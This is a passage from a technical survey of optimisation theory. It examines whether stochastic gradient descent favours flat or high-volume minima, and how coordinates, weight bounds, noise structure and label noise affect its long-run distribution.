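The large exponents that make the volume argument look decisive in high dimensions also make it very sensitive to the choice of coordinates. For example, suppose a loss has two narrow wells of the same shape, one where all d weights equal 1 and one where they all equal 10. Langevin dynamics in w gives them equal probability. If one trains the logarithms of the weights instead, the well at 10 becomes ten times narrower in every direction, and the well at 1 gets 10^d times its probability. Even with the second well at 1.01, the ratio in a million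 dimensions would be 10^4321, the same as between two basins when one is one per cent wider in every direction.

A linear change of coordinates has a constant Jacobian, which cancels in the normalisation. Multiplying one layer by a fixed constant therefore does not change the Gibbs distribution, as long as any bound on the weights changes with it. *Dimension-free regimes for unadjusted Langevin in ridge-separable models* (2026) proves that rotating the coordinates does not change the distribution of the whole path of Langevin dynamics.

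Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, argue that changing coordinates causes inconsistencies only when people forget the metric, the rule for measuring distances in weight space. If one converts the metric along with the weights, the determinant of the Hessian, the path of gradient descent and the peaks of a density all stay the same. This makes the descriptions consistent, but someone still has to choose the original metric.

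Kristiadi and colleagues also show how much a careless conversion can change the estimated mass. They rewrote a trained network with weight normalisation, which stores the length and direction of weight vectors separately, and then used Laplace's method to estimate the log marginal likelihood, a Bayesian counterpart of the log Gibbs mass. The loss term stayed at 143.4, but the estimate fell from −212.7 to −227.1, with an uncertainty of about 3.5 on each. The estimated mass therefore fell by a factor of roughly two million for the same network, although part of the change comes from the extra parameters that weight normalisation introduces.

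### Does training settle the choice?

The choice of coordinates for measuring volume is not arbitrary when predicting where a training run will end. SGD updates particular numbers stored in a computer, and only the coordinates given by those numbers matter for the prediction.

This answers the objection for a single algorithm, but the preference for large volume then depends partly on the engineer's choices. Two networks can represent exactly the same functions, yet those functions can have different volumes in each. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) exploit this in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*. They replace each weight of a model with a cubic formula in two trained numbers, chosen so that the geometry favours the values −1 and +1. Their model performs about as well as one with an explicit, tuned penalty that pushes its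 weights towards those values.

The choice of optimiser also matters because it can effectively change the metric. Adam, a popular relative of SGD, does this by giving each weight its own step size. When Kristiadi and colleagues took this metric into account, they found that Adam's minima were much sharper than SGD's, as measured by the trace of the Hessian.

A claim that good solutions fill most of weight space needs to specify the coordinates. If the claim holds in the standard ones, it may well explain something about standard training. But we would still need to explain why those coordinates favour functions that generalise, which the Gibbs formula doesn't do.

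### The bound can decide the winner

Even in fixed coordinates, the normalising constant of the Gibbs distribution is usually infinite when the zero-loss set Z0 is unbounded. The distribution then exists only with weight decay or a bound on the weights, such as the torus that Zhang and colleagues used.

In the linear model with w1 + w2 = 1, the prediction on the input (1, 0) is w1, and its distribution depends on the bound on the weights. If the weights must lie within distance 1 of the origin, the Gibbs distribution at low temperature spreads this prediction evenly from 0 to 1. If they must lie within distance 10, the range is −6.6 to 7.6, although the training data and the loss are the same.

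A bound has a stronger effect in high dimensions. Shrinking the radius of a d-dimensional ball by a fraction δ multiplies its volume by (1 − δ)^d. For a million dimensions and δ = 0.00001, this factor is about e^(−10), so more than 99.99 per cent of the ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.001 per cent of its radius.

The same happens in a linear model with 940,000 free dimensions, because its solutions inside a ball form a ball of 940,000 dimensions. If the radius R is much larger than the smallest norm that fits the data, only about 10^(−4103) of the solutions have a norm below 0.99R. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm, whereas a typical Gibbs sample has a norm close to R.

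On the hyperbola, the mass is spread evenly over the logarithm of w1, so moving the bound outwards adds mass only slowly. Deep networks may be more sensitive to the bound, because its effect depends on how fast each family of solutions grows with the radius. If one family spreads outwards in 1,000 more dimensions than another, with the same curvatures, making the bound ten times as wide multiplies the first family's probability relative to the second by 10^1000.

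### Weight decay as a prior

Weight decay adds the penalty (μ/2)|w|² to the loss, where μ sets its strength. The Gibbs density becomes

exp(−L(w)/T) · exp(−μ|w|²/(2T)),

and the second factor is a Gaussian prior with variance T/μ for each weight. With T = 0.0004 and μ = 0.0005, the variance is 0.8. This makes the normalising constant finite, but it doesn't pull a typical sample close to the solution of smallest norm. In the linear model with 940,000 free dimensions, the typical distance from that solution is √(940,000 × 0.8), or about 870.

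Letting μ go to zero does not remove the arbitrary choice. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends on the order of the limits. For the toy network, let p = w1·w2 be the effective weight. If the temperature T goes to zero first and μ second, the distribution concentrates on the solutions with the smallest norm. If μ goes to zero at a fixed temperature, the weights have no limiting distribution, because they go to infinity along the valley. The distribution of p still converges, to a density proportional to exp(−L/T), with no extra preference for particular values of p.

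Portilheiro and colleagues prove that, in the second limit, all the probability goes to networks that output zero on every training input, provided such "dead" networks occupy a positive share of weight space. They call this "heat death". Typical ReLU networks meet the condition, since a layer with suitably negative weights blocks every signal. In their proof, the weights are written as √(T/μ) times a standard Gaussian vector. The outputs of a bias-free network with k layers are then (T/μ)^(k/2) times what they would be with the Gaussian vector as its weights. As μ falls, any nonzero output and its loss become enormous, while a dead network keeps the same moderate loss.

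Here volume clearly outweighs loss, but the theorem doesn't specify how weak the decay must be in a network of ordinary size. In simulations of a small network with three hidden layers, run at a temperature of 0.2 without weight decay, the share of dead networks rose towards one over time, and the average loss also rose. That temperature is about 500 times the rough estimate of 0.0004 for SGD.

Without weight decay, the length of the run sets the bound instead. After time t, Langevin noise alone gives an unconstrained weight a variance of 2Tt, which equals the prior variance T/μ when μ = 1/(2t). Portilheiro and colleagues prove that, for networks whose effective weights are products of separate weights, Langevin dynamics without decay approaches the Gibbs distribution with this decay, which weakens as t grows. If each step counts as a time η, 100,000 steps with η = 0.1 correspond to μ = 0.00005.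 Experiments that draw networks at random avoid an infinite volume by measuring it under the distribution used for initialisation.

### Networks whose weights live on a sphere

Many practical networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size, so multiplying all the weights before such a layer by a positive constant does not change the output. In a fully scale-invariant network, the loss depends only on the direction of the weight vector, which is a point on the unit sphere. The sphere has a finite area, so a Gibbs distribution over directions exists without any further bound.

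The length r of the weight vector still matters because it sets the temperature. At radius r, the gradient is r times smaller than at radius 1, and a step of a given length turns the weight vector through an angle r times smaller. The effective learning rate on the unit sphere is therefore η/r². If the batch gradient at radius 1 has the same variance v at every point and in every direction along the sphere, the temperature is ηv/(2r²).

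Weight decay determines r. The gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, so by Pythagoras' theorem each noisy step lengthens it, adding about η²v(d − 1)/r² to r². Weight decay removes about 2ημr² per step. These balance when

r⁴ = ηv(d − 1)/(2μ), which gives T = √(ημv / (2(d − 1))).

Stronger weight decay thus raises the temperature, because shorter weight vectors turn through larger angles. In an ordinary network, it narrows the prior instead. Sadrtdinov and colleagues note in their 2025 ideal-gas study that these formulas match the gas law, with weight decay as the pressure and r²/2 as the volume. This "volume" measures the length of the weight vector, not the size of a basin.

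The theory was tested on a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many combinations of η and μ. When the formula used the measured gradient noise, it closely predicted the radius except at large η and μ. The theory assumes that the noise variance v is constant, but in these runs v depended mainly on the product ημ.

A second test concerned the entropy S of the weights. The gas analogy predicts that

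∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log μ = (d − 1)/2.

Smoothed entropy estimates for ResNet-18 satisfied this to within 3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 5.6 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The largest errors for a simpler network with four convolutional layers were 17.6 and 23.3 per cent.

This agreement is weaker evidence for a Gibbs distribution than it seems. The entropy is the entropy of the direction plus (d − 1) log r. If the distribution of directions depends on η and μ only through their product, the entropy of the direction cancels in the difference. The rest of the difference comes from the radius formula, in which log r contains ¼ log η − ¼ log μ. Any distribution of directions with this dependence would produce the same agreement, whether or not it favoured large volumes. Sadrtdinov and colleagues checked the Gibbs form directly only in a three-dimensional simulation with isotropic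 noise added by hand. For real networks, they replace the training loss with an unknown potential because the noise is not isotropic.

The main networks were deliberately kept too small to fit all the training data. In a wider ResNet-18 that could fit it, the loss and the radius levelled off only at the three highest effective learning rates. At lower rates, the loss and the gradient noise were still falling steadily after about 10,000 steps. As v shrinks towards zero, the formula gives no fixed temperature, and the run heads for a single minimum instead of a stationary distribution over many.

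## What distribution SGD itself settles into

The Gibbs distribution is the long-run distribution of Langevin dynamics, which takes infinitely small steps with noise that is equally strong in every direction and never fades. SGD takes finite steps, and its noise is much stronger in some directions than in others and disappears once the network fits every example. Each difference changes the long-run distribution, so it helps to introduce them one at a time.

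### Finite steps

Take a single weight with loss L = ½hw² and batch-gradient noise ξ of variance 1. One step of SGD is

w ← (1 − ηh)w − ηξ.

If w has variance S before the step, it has variance (1 − ηh)²S + η² after it. In the stationary state the two are equal, which gives

S = η / [2h(1 − ηh/2)].

The temperature here is T = η/2, so the Gibbs distribution has variance T/h = η/(2h). The true variance is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ηh/2). With η = 0.1, it is half a per cent larger than the Gibbs value at h = 0.1, twice as large at h = 10, and twenty times as large at h = 19, where the weight varies as widely as it would in a direction with curvature 1. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives the general formula for any number of weights and any noise covariance, and reports that it fits experiments much better than the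 continuous-time version.

Equipartition also fails. The average excess loss in a direction is T/(2 − ηh), which is close to the Gibbs value T/2 only when ηh is small, so steeper directions contribute more than flatter ones. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) derives the same formula for Langevin noise added in finite steps.

At h = 2/η the variance becomes infinite, because each step moves the weight to the same distance on the other side of the minimum. SGD cannot stay in a minimum whose curvature exceeds 2/η in even one direction, whatever the minimum's volume. This can reverse the Gibbs ranking. A minimum with one curvature of 100 and 99 curvatures of 1 has more Gibbs mass than a minimum with 100 curvatures of 1.2. But with η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so SGD leaves the first minimum and can stay in the second.

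The limit matters in practice because networks trained by gradient descent typically operate with a largest curvature close to 2/η, according to *Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026). Schmid and Murray derive equations for the mean and covariance C of the weights over many runs. The mean descends the loss L + ½tr(CH), so the spread of the weights pushes training away from high curvature. When the curvature exceeds 2/η, the covariance grows without bound, an effect that the usual stochastic differential equations do not capture. The equations for the mean and covariance predicted runs of a linear and a nonlinear network better than noiseless gradient flow did, except where the weight distribution was far from Gaussian.

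Differences in curvature between batches lower the limit further. If a batch has curvature h_b in some direction, one step multiplies the variance there by the average of (1 − ηh_b)² over batches. When the standard deviation of h_b equals its mean h, this average exceeds 1 once h exceeds 1/η, half the usual limit. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, raises the limit. By Liu and colleagues' formula, a fraction of 0.9 raises it to 3.8/η, but also makes the temperature ten times as high.

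### Noise that is stronger in some directions

In the long run, Langevin dynamics moves from any region A to any region B as often as from B to A, which physicists call detailed balance. A distribution can be stationary without detailed balance. If the weights go round a loop from A to B to C and back to A more often than they go round it in reverse, each region can still gain as much probability as it loses, so the distribution stays constant while a probability current circulates.

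To see when this happens, replace the equal noise with noise of constant covariance 2TD, where D is an invertible matrix. The current vanishes everywhere only if

p∇L + T·D∇p = 0, or equivalently ∇log p = −D⁻¹∇L/T.

The left side of the second equation is a gradient, so its matrix of derivatives is symmetric. Near a minimum with Hessian H, the right side has this property only if D⁻¹H is symmetric, which requires D and H to have the same eigenvectors.

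For example, let L = ½(w1² + 3w2²), and let the noise have equal variance in both weights but a correlation of ½ between them. The stationary distribution p is then a tilted Gaussian, and probability circulates around the minimum about once every 13 units of time. The effective potential is Φ = −T log p, shifted to be zero at the minimum. The loss is 2 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), but Φ is 1.54 at (1, 1) and 3.38 at (1, −1), so the probability density is much higher at (1, 1).

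If D and H share their eigenvectors, the current vanishes near the minimum, but Φ can still differ from L. Liu and colleagues consider noise with a covariance proportional to the Hessian, a common though crude approximation for batch noise near a minimum. For small η the weights then spread equally far in every direction, because the noise is stronger in steep directions by just enough to cancel the stronger pull towards the minimum, and Φ is proportional to |w|². The width of the distribution around the minimum therefore does not depend on the curvatures that determine the Gibbs mass.

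Chaudhari and Soatto treat the general case, assuming that a unique stationary distribution exists and that the force driving the current has zero divergence. They prove that continuous-time SGD minimises a free energy equal to the average of Φ minus T times the entropy. This is the Gibbs free energy with Φ in place of L, so volume still matters. But two zero-loss minima can have different values of Φ. The factor exp(−Φ/T) could then outweigh the difference in their volumes, though nobody has computed Φ for a realistic network.

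Chaudhari and Soatto also measured how uneven the noise is. In three small networks trained on MNIST and the CIFAR data sets, the rank of the noise covariance was only 0.3 to 2 per cent of its dimension, so there was no measurable noise in nearly all directions. The nonzero eigenvalues varied over a very wide range.

Chaudhari and Soatto's evidence for circulating currents is weaker. They trained a small network on shrunken MNIST images for 100,000 passes through the data and recorded the weights after each pass. The weight changes contained slow, regular components, and the weights remained correlated over long intervals. They interpret this as motion around closed loops. But a slow drift along nearly flat directions would produce similar correlations, so the recordings do not establish that the weights ever returned to earlier values.

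They illustrate the currents with a potential that has two wells and a saddle between them. With a strong enough rotating force, the weights circle the saddle instead of settling in either well. The total force in this example isn't the gradient of any loss, so the example proves that noisy dynamics can produce such cycles, but not that SGD does.

### Noise that vanishes at zero loss

Chaudhari and Soatto found almost the same noise covariance at 20, 40 and 100 per cent of training, and concluded that the noise hardly depends on the weights. This can't remain true up to an exact fit, where every batch has zero gradient and so there is no noise. In their long MNIST run, the full gradient stayed large and shrank only about threefold, so that network was probably far from an exact fit.

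Wojtowytsch studies the simplest noise that fades in the right way. It is equally strong in every direction, and its variance is σL(w), where σ is now a constant that gives the noise variance per unit of loss. With his form of the Fokker-Planck equation, the current vanishes if

ησL∇p + (1 + ησ)p∇L = 0.

The solution is a power of the loss:

p ∝ L^(−(1 + 1/(ησ))).

The Gibbs density barely changes once the loss is well below T. The power-law density keeps growing as the loss falls, by the same factor each time the loss halves, and is infinite on the zero-loss set Z0.

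Whether this is a probability distribution depends on the codimension c. At a small distance r from Z0, the loss is proportional to r² and the volume of a thin shell to r^(c−1). The total probability near Z0 is finite only if 2(1 + 1/(ησ)) is less than c, which means

ησ > 2/(c − 2).

The threshold is about 4×10⁻⁵ for c = 50,000, which is one constraint per CIFAR-10 training image. Wojtowytsch's Fokker-Planck equation omits the usual factor of ½, and restoring it doubles the threshold.

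Above the threshold, noise overcomes the pull of the gradient. In many dimensions, a random kick is almost perpendicular to the line back to Z0, so by Pythagoras' theorem it increases the distance. When all the normal directions have curvature h, the gradient reduces the logarithm of the distance at rate h, while the kicks increase it at rate (c − 2)ησh/4. The two rates are equal when ησ = 4/(c − 2), the doubled threshold. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the corresponding test for actual SGD steps. A global minimiser is stable if its Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which the logarithm of a small displacement grows, is negative.

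We can roughly estimate when real training would cross the threshold. Let G be the average squared length of the gradients of the outputs, which equals the Hessian trace on Z0. With squared error, the total variance of the batch noise is then about 2GL/B. If this noise were spread evenly over the c normal directions, it would exceed the doubled threshold only when ηG/B is above 2. With η = 0.1 and B = 128, this requires a Hessian trace above about 2,600. Under these assumptions, SGD can't settle at minima with a larger trace. This again differs from the Gibbs distribution, which gives more weight to minima with a small determinant.

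The power law also needs a loss that grows fast enough far from the origin. If Z0 is bounded and the loss grows as |w|^γ at large |w|, both ends of the integral are finite for some noise strength only if γ is greater than 2d/c. With a million weights and 50,000 constraints, the loss would have to grow faster than the fortieth power of the distance from the origin. The squared loss of a bias-free ReLU network with k layers grows at most as the 2k-th power, so even 20 layers would not be enough. Wojtowytsch shows that an unbounded Z0 is possible if the loss becomes steep enough along it, but he expects the finite size of SGD's steps to dominate in that case.

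Below the threshold, any stationary distribution has all its probability on Z0. The weights don't move once they are in Z0, so every distribution on Z0 is stationary, and stationarity doesn't determine which minimum SGD reaches. Wojtowytsch expects each run to converge to a solution near its initial weights, although he doesn't prove this for the continuous-time model.

Results in simpler settings agree with this picture. *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science* (2026) considers losses that curve upwards in every direction and therefore have only one minimum. If each example's gradient is zero at that minimum, SGD with a small constant learning rate converges to it geometrically. Otherwise SGD keeps fluctuating around it. Corlouer and colleagues studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several trained matrices in a row. They followed each component of the target matrix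 separately, assuming that the layers stay balanced and aligned with the target. The noise in a component peaks before the network has fully learned it and then falls to zero, so the stationary distribution collapses to a single point. If the labels contain random errors, the noise never disappears and the stationary distribution is approximately Gibbs. Separately, label noise makes the weights drift slowly along Z0.

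Wojtowytsch's power law shows how these cases are connected. Suppose the lowest loss is L_min > 0, because the network is too small, the labels are noisy or weight decay prevents an exact fit. Close to the minimum, the power law is approximately

exp(−(L − L_min)/(ησL_min)),

a Gibbs distribution with temperature ησL_min in his units. The temperature falls in proportion to the lowest loss and reaches zero when an exact fit becomes possible.

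### Does fading noise change which minima count as flat?

As ησ falls towards the threshold from above, the power-law distribution concentrates on Z0. Its density at each point is proportional to the average of (νᵀH⊥ν)^(−c/2) over all unit vectors ν perpendicular to Z0, where H⊥ is the Hessian in those directions. Wojtowytsch compares this with the Gibbs density det(H⊥)^(−1/2) for c = 2. For curvatures h1 and h2, the Gibbs density is 1/√(h1h2). He evaluates the power-law density as one divided by the arithmetic-geometric mean of h1 and h2, which lies between √(h1h2) and their ordinary average. A single flat direction would then raise the density much less than under Gibbs. For curvatures of 1 and 0.0001, the Gibbs factor is 100 and his is about 7.

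This difference appears to come from a slip in the calculation. For c = 2 the exponent −c/2 is −1, and the average of 1/(h1cos²φ + h2sin²φ) over all angles φ is 1/√(h1h2). The arithmetic-geometric mean appears only because his integral contains an extra square root. The two densities agree for every c, because rescaling the perpendicular displacements by H⊥^(1/2) makes the loss half the squared distance at every point of Z0. The points then differ only in the volume factor det(H⊥)^(−1/2).

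The agreement arises because, if noise is equally strong in all directions and its strength depends only on the loss, the zero-current density also depends only on the loss. Parts of Z0 then differ in probability only because different amounts of low-loss volume surround them. So noise that fades with the loss doesn't by itself remove the preference for volume, provided a stationary density exists.

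Real gradient noise doesn't depend on the loss alone. Wojtowytsch gives the example of two networks with the same loss, one slightly wrong on all the data and the other badly wrong on a few examples. There is no reason to expect similar noise in both. His model also leaves out the low rank of the noise, so its agreement with the Gibbs determinant doesn't show that SGD agrees with it too.

### Heavy-tailed noise

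Differences between batches can also give the long-run distribution heavy tails, which make large deviations far more common than under a Gaussian. Suppose that ηh_b is 0.5 for half of the batches and 2.5 for the rest. Each step then multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by 0.5 or −1.5. One step of each kind shrinks the displacement by a quarter, so a typical run is drawn towards the minimum, but a streak of batches with ηh_b = 2.5 can move the weight far away. The average size of the multiplier is exactly 1. If the gradient also has some noise at the minimum, a theorem by Harry Kesten then implies that the probability of the weight being further than z from the minimum falls only as 1/z, so the variance is infinite.

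Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, review several proofs that such power-law tails arise under broad conditions. They point out that these results describe the distribution very far from the origin and don't determine which minima SGD prefers.

Other work proposes that the batch noise itself is heavy-tailed. The continuous-time model then has jumps in place of Brownian motion, as Wojtowytsch explains. The weights can jump across a loss barrier without climbing it, and the Fokker-Planck equation that leads to the Gibbs distribution no longer applies.

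### A theorem for small learning rates

Azizian and colleagues' theorem applies to SGD with finite steps and allows noise that is uneven and varies with the weights. For small learning rates, it gives the long-run probability that SGD is near each connected component of the set of critical points. The method comes from large deviations theory, which estimates the probabilities of rare events.

The calculation starts with a cost for every path through weight space, the action S. For small η, the probability that SGD follows a given path is roughly exp(−S/η). If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance σ² in every direction and at every point, where σ² now refers to the batch gradient, the action is

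S = ∫ |dw/dt + ∇L|² / (2σ²) dt.

For a path straight down the gradient, dw/dt = −∇L and the integral is zero, because SGD can follow the path without noise. For the same path in reverse, dw/dt = +∇L and the integral is 2ΔL/σ², where ΔL is the increase in loss along the path.

The transition action from one component to another is the lowest action of any path between them. SGD moves between neighbouring components with probabilities of order exp(−(transition action)/η), so we can treat the components as the states of a random process that jumps from one to another. A spanning tree for a given component has one arrow out of every other component, arranged so that following the arrows always leads to the given one. The component's energy E is the smallest sum of transition actions along the arrows of any such tree. Its long-run probability is proportional to exp(−E/η), up to an error in the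 exponent that is small compared with 1/η, so a component is likely if low-action paths lead to it from all the others.

For example, suppose two minima, A and C, have losses 0 and 0.1, and the lowest pass between them has loss 0.3. Moving from C to A means climbing 0.2, which gives A an energy of 0.4/σ². Moving from A to C means climbing 0.3, which gives C an energy of 0.6/σ². The height of the pass cancels when we subtract the energies, leaving 0.2/σ², which is 2/σ² times the difference in loss. In general, constant isotropic Gaussian noise gives E = 2L/σ² plus a constant. The probabilities are then of order exp(−2L/(ησ²)), the Gibbs factor with temperature T = ησ²/2.

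If the noise variance on C's side of the pass is instead half the variance σ² on A's side, the barrier to leaving C is 0.8/σ², while the barrier to leaving A is still 0.6/σ². SGD then ends up mostly in C, although A has the lower loss. The component with the lowest energy, which holds nearly all the probability when η is small, therefore need not contain the global minimum.

The theorem can even produce a preference for flat minima that has nothing to do with volume. Azizian and colleagues consider a minimum near which the noise variance is proportional to the loss and, in each direction, to the curvature h. If the variance is σ²hL, climbing from loss L1 to loss L2 in that direction costs

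(2/(σ²h)) · ln(L2/L1).

Halving the curvature doubles the effective barrier to escape, so flat minima are harder for SGD to leave. The barrier depends only logarithmically on the depth of the minimum. In this model, flatness affects the exponent of the probability, whereas in the Gibbs calculation it affects only the volume factor. As L1 tends to zero, the barrier becomes infinite and SGD never leaves, which matches Wojtowytsch's result that any distribution on Z0 is stationary.

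### What the theorem cannot resolve

The theorem gives the limit of η times the logarithm of each probability as η goes to zero with the dimension fixed. If two minima are equally deep and differ only in volume, the logarithm of their volume ratio stays constant, or grows only like log(1/η) if they have different numbers of flat directions. In both cases, η times this logarithm goes to zero.

The function that Azizian and colleagues use as an illustration has two weights and four minima, all with zero loss. Under constant isotropic noise, all four minima have the same energy, but their Hessian determinants differ, so Laplace's method gives them 34, 28, 22 and 16 per cent of the probability in the limit. The theorem leaves out this determinant factor, which could be far bigger in a large network. The theorem is therefore not evidence for or against the volume argument.

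Its other conclusions also hold only when η is small enough for the dimension. One is that SGD spends nearly all its time close to critical points. But with a million directions of curvature 1, typical weights come within 0.1 of the minimum only at temperatures below about 10⁻⁸. Even where the theorem applies, it leaves open how long SGD takes to reach the stationary distribution. At a fixed learning rate, this time can grow exponentially with 1/η, as Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization*.

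In *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon*, Athreya, Bhattacharya and Borkar (2026) combine Azizian and colleagues' theorem with Hwang's result on the low-temperature limit to argue that, among minima with equal effective potential, SGD favours those with a small Hessian determinant. However, Hwang's result applies to densities with the exact Gibbs form, while Azizian and colleagues determine the probabilities only up to a factor of exp(±ε/η), where ε is a small tolerance. For small η this factor can outweigh any fixed ratio of determinants, so the two results together don't establish the preference.

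The more basic obstacle is that the theorem requires some noise in every direction at every point of weight space. This fails on Z0, where the network fits the data exactly and there is no noise. With batch noise on a finite data set, it also fails away from Z0 if the network has one output and at least as many weights as training examples. The noise is a combination of the n example gradients, each minus the full gradient. These differences sum to zero, so they span at most n − 1 directions. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, at least 950,001 directions have no noise at any given point. Adding a little isotropic noise to every step, as in the modified algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, would satisfy the condition, but the long-run distribution would then depend on noise that ordinary SGD doesn't have.

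## How noise moves the weights along the zero-loss set

Batch noise disappears on the zero-loss set Z0, so we can't use a long-run distribution to predict which solution SGD ends at. Two other effects can explain the outcome without one. As long as some noise remains, it makes the weights drift slowly along Z0, usually towards lower curvature. SGD also leaves unstable solutions, however much volume surrounds them.

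### Noise across a valley, drift along it

Think of Z0 as the floor of a valley. Let u be the position along the floor and v the distance from it, and let the curvature h vary along the valley, so that L = ½h(u)v². On the floor itself the gradient is zero. But noise keeps v away from zero, and there the loss also has a slope along the valley, ½h′(u)v². This slope has the same sign on both sides of the floor, so it doesn't average out. If v has variance S, the average push along the valley is

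−½ h′(u) S,

which points towards lower curvature. Nothing along the floor pushes back, so the small pushes add up.

The type of noise determines S, and therefore which quantity the drift reduces. With Langevin noise, S = T/h, so the drift is −(T/2)h′/h, the negative gradient of (T/2) ln h. If the noise variance is proportional to h, as in the model of Liu and colleagues, S is the same at every curvature and the drift is −½Sh′, the negative gradient of ½Sh. When several directions lead out of Z0, their contributions add, so the drift lowers the logarithm of the Hessian determinant under Langevin noise, and the trace of the Hessian when the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian.

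Label noise is of the proportional kind. At every step one adds a fresh random number, say +δ or −δ, to the target before computing the gradient. For the toy network with loss ½(w1·w2 − 1)², let e be the output minus the noisy target. One step is

w1 ← w1 − ηe·w2, w2 ← w2 − ηe·w1.

Squaring both and subtracting, the cross terms cancel exactly:

w1² − w2² ← (1 − η²e²)(w1² − w2²).

Every error therefore shrinks the imbalance between the two squared weights. The curvature on the hyperbola is √((w1² − w2²)² + 4), which falls as the imbalance shrinks, so the weights drift towards the flattest solutions, (1, 1) or (−1, −1). With η = δ = 0.1 and a start at (2, ½), the distance from the hyperbola settles within a few steps, but halving the imbalance takes about 6,000. Halving the learning rate makes the drift about four times slower. Without label noise, e goes to zero and the drift stops. If training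 starts near the same point with an error of 0.5, the imbalance shrinks by less than half a per cent before the drift stops.

Langevin noise also pushes the weights towards (1, 1), but it moves them randomly along the hyperbola too. The random motion is stronger than the push, so the weights wander without bound.

### The label-noise theorems

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general version for squared error. A zero-loss solution attracts SGD with label noise if and only if it is a local minimum, within Z0, of

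(1/n) Σ |∇f_i|²,

the average squared length of the output gradients. On Z0 this equals the Hessian trace. Their proof follows the weights for about η^(−1.6) steps, during which they move a distance of order η^0.4, and this distance vanishes as η goes to zero.

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* extends the analysis to any noise covariance and to 1/η² steps, the natural time scale of the drift. It proves that SGD's weights after t/η² steps converge in distribution to a random process on Z0 as η goes to zero. The theorem requires a smooth loss, a smooth Z0 on which the Hessian has constant rank, and a limiting process that stays in the region from which gradient descent leads back to Z0. For label noise, the limit is deterministic. The noise lies along the output gradients, which are perpendicular to Z0, so the weights move along Z0 only through the steady drift that lowers the Hessian's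 trace.

For isotropic noise, the limit is Brownian motion on Z0 plus a drift toward lower log det(H⊥). The printed drift is twice as strong as the general theorem implies. With the correct factor, the long-run density, where one exists, is proportional to det(H⊥)^(−1/2), so the Gibbs rule is a special case. Isotropic noise differs from label noise in more than having the determinant in place of the trace. Under isotropic noise the weights sample Z0, so the area of a region affects how much time they spend there. Label noise instead moves them downhill on the trace, regardless of how many sharper solutions exist elsewhere.

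Learning rates in practice are not infinitesimal. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, keep η finite and find that label noise acts like a penalty added to the loss:

L(w) − (δ²/2B) Σ ln(1 − ηh_i/2),

where the h_i are the Hessian's eigenvalues. For small η the penalty is ηδ²/(4B) times the trace. As η approaches 2/h_max, the term for the largest eigenvalue takes over. Momentum of 0.9 makes the effect ten times as strong.

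The result assumes outputs whose first three derivatives are bounded (which excludes ReLU), a learning rate safely below the stability limit, a loss that isn't too flat near its minima, and a start close to a solution. Under these conditions, SGD passes near an approximately stationary point of the penalised loss after slightly more than η^(−2) steps. That point needn't be the flattest solution, or even a local minimum of the penalised loss.

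Their experiments are nevertheless encouraging. They started a ResNet18 from two sets of weights that fit all of CIFAR-10's training labels but had test accuracies of only 76 and 48 per cent. Ordinary SGD would stay at both. When they randomly flipped a fifth of the labels during training, the network moved to solutions with a smaller Hessian trace. From the first set, it matched the accuracy of ordinary SGD started from random weights, and from the second it came within one percentage point.

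Blanc and colleagues point out that training with label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a data set that holds two copies of each example, with targets y + δ and y − δ. The theory of label noise therefore suits data that the network can't fit exactly. Batch noise in general is harder to analyse, because the quantity that the drift reduces can change from point to point. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which batch SGD cycles forever, so no fixed measure of flatness can describe its drift there. Chaudhari and Soatto had shown such cycles only for a force that wasn't the gradient of any loss.

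### Label noise against Gaussian noise

HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, compared the two kinds of noise on a problem where the right answer is known. The model is

f(x; w) = Σ w_j² x_j,

with Gaussian inputs. In the true solution r of the weights are 1 and all the others are 0, and there are far fewer examples than weights. All weights start at the same value τ, which may be large. From a large start, plain gradient descent goes to a nearby solution that fits the data and predicts badly.

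With label noise, SGD recovers the true weights to any chosen accuracy, with probability at least 0.9, from about r² examples (ignoring logarithmic factors). The learning rate has to fall in three stages. This works because the noise in each weight is proportional to the weight itself. Suppose a number starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. Its average stays at 1, but its logarithm falls by about 0.005 per step on average, so after 1,000 steps a typical value is about 0.007. In the same way, the noise shrinks weights that aren't needed to fit the data, while the gradient keeps the needed ones from shrinking.

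With Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, Langevin dynamics can lack a stationary distribution even in the simplest case, where all the true weights are zero. If the number of examples n is at most a third of the number of weights d, then with probability at least 0.9 over the data, the Gibbs distribution can't be normalised at any temperature. The true solution, w = 0, is the flattest one, but the solutions also include a cone of dimension d − n that stretches to infinity. Measured in the squared weights, the mass density at distance R falls as R^(−d/2), while the volume of the cone grows as R^(d−n). When d is more than 2n, the volume grows faster than the density falls, so the total mass is infinite. The volume argument therefore describes the Gibbs distribution correctly in this model, but the larger volume far from the flattest solution draws Langevin dynamics away from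 it.

The two theorems hold under different conditions. The negative theorem applies only when there is neither weight decay nor a bound on the weights. The positive theorem requires label noise of order τ²d², which is about 10,000 for 100 weights that start at 1, but the experiments used noise of size 1.

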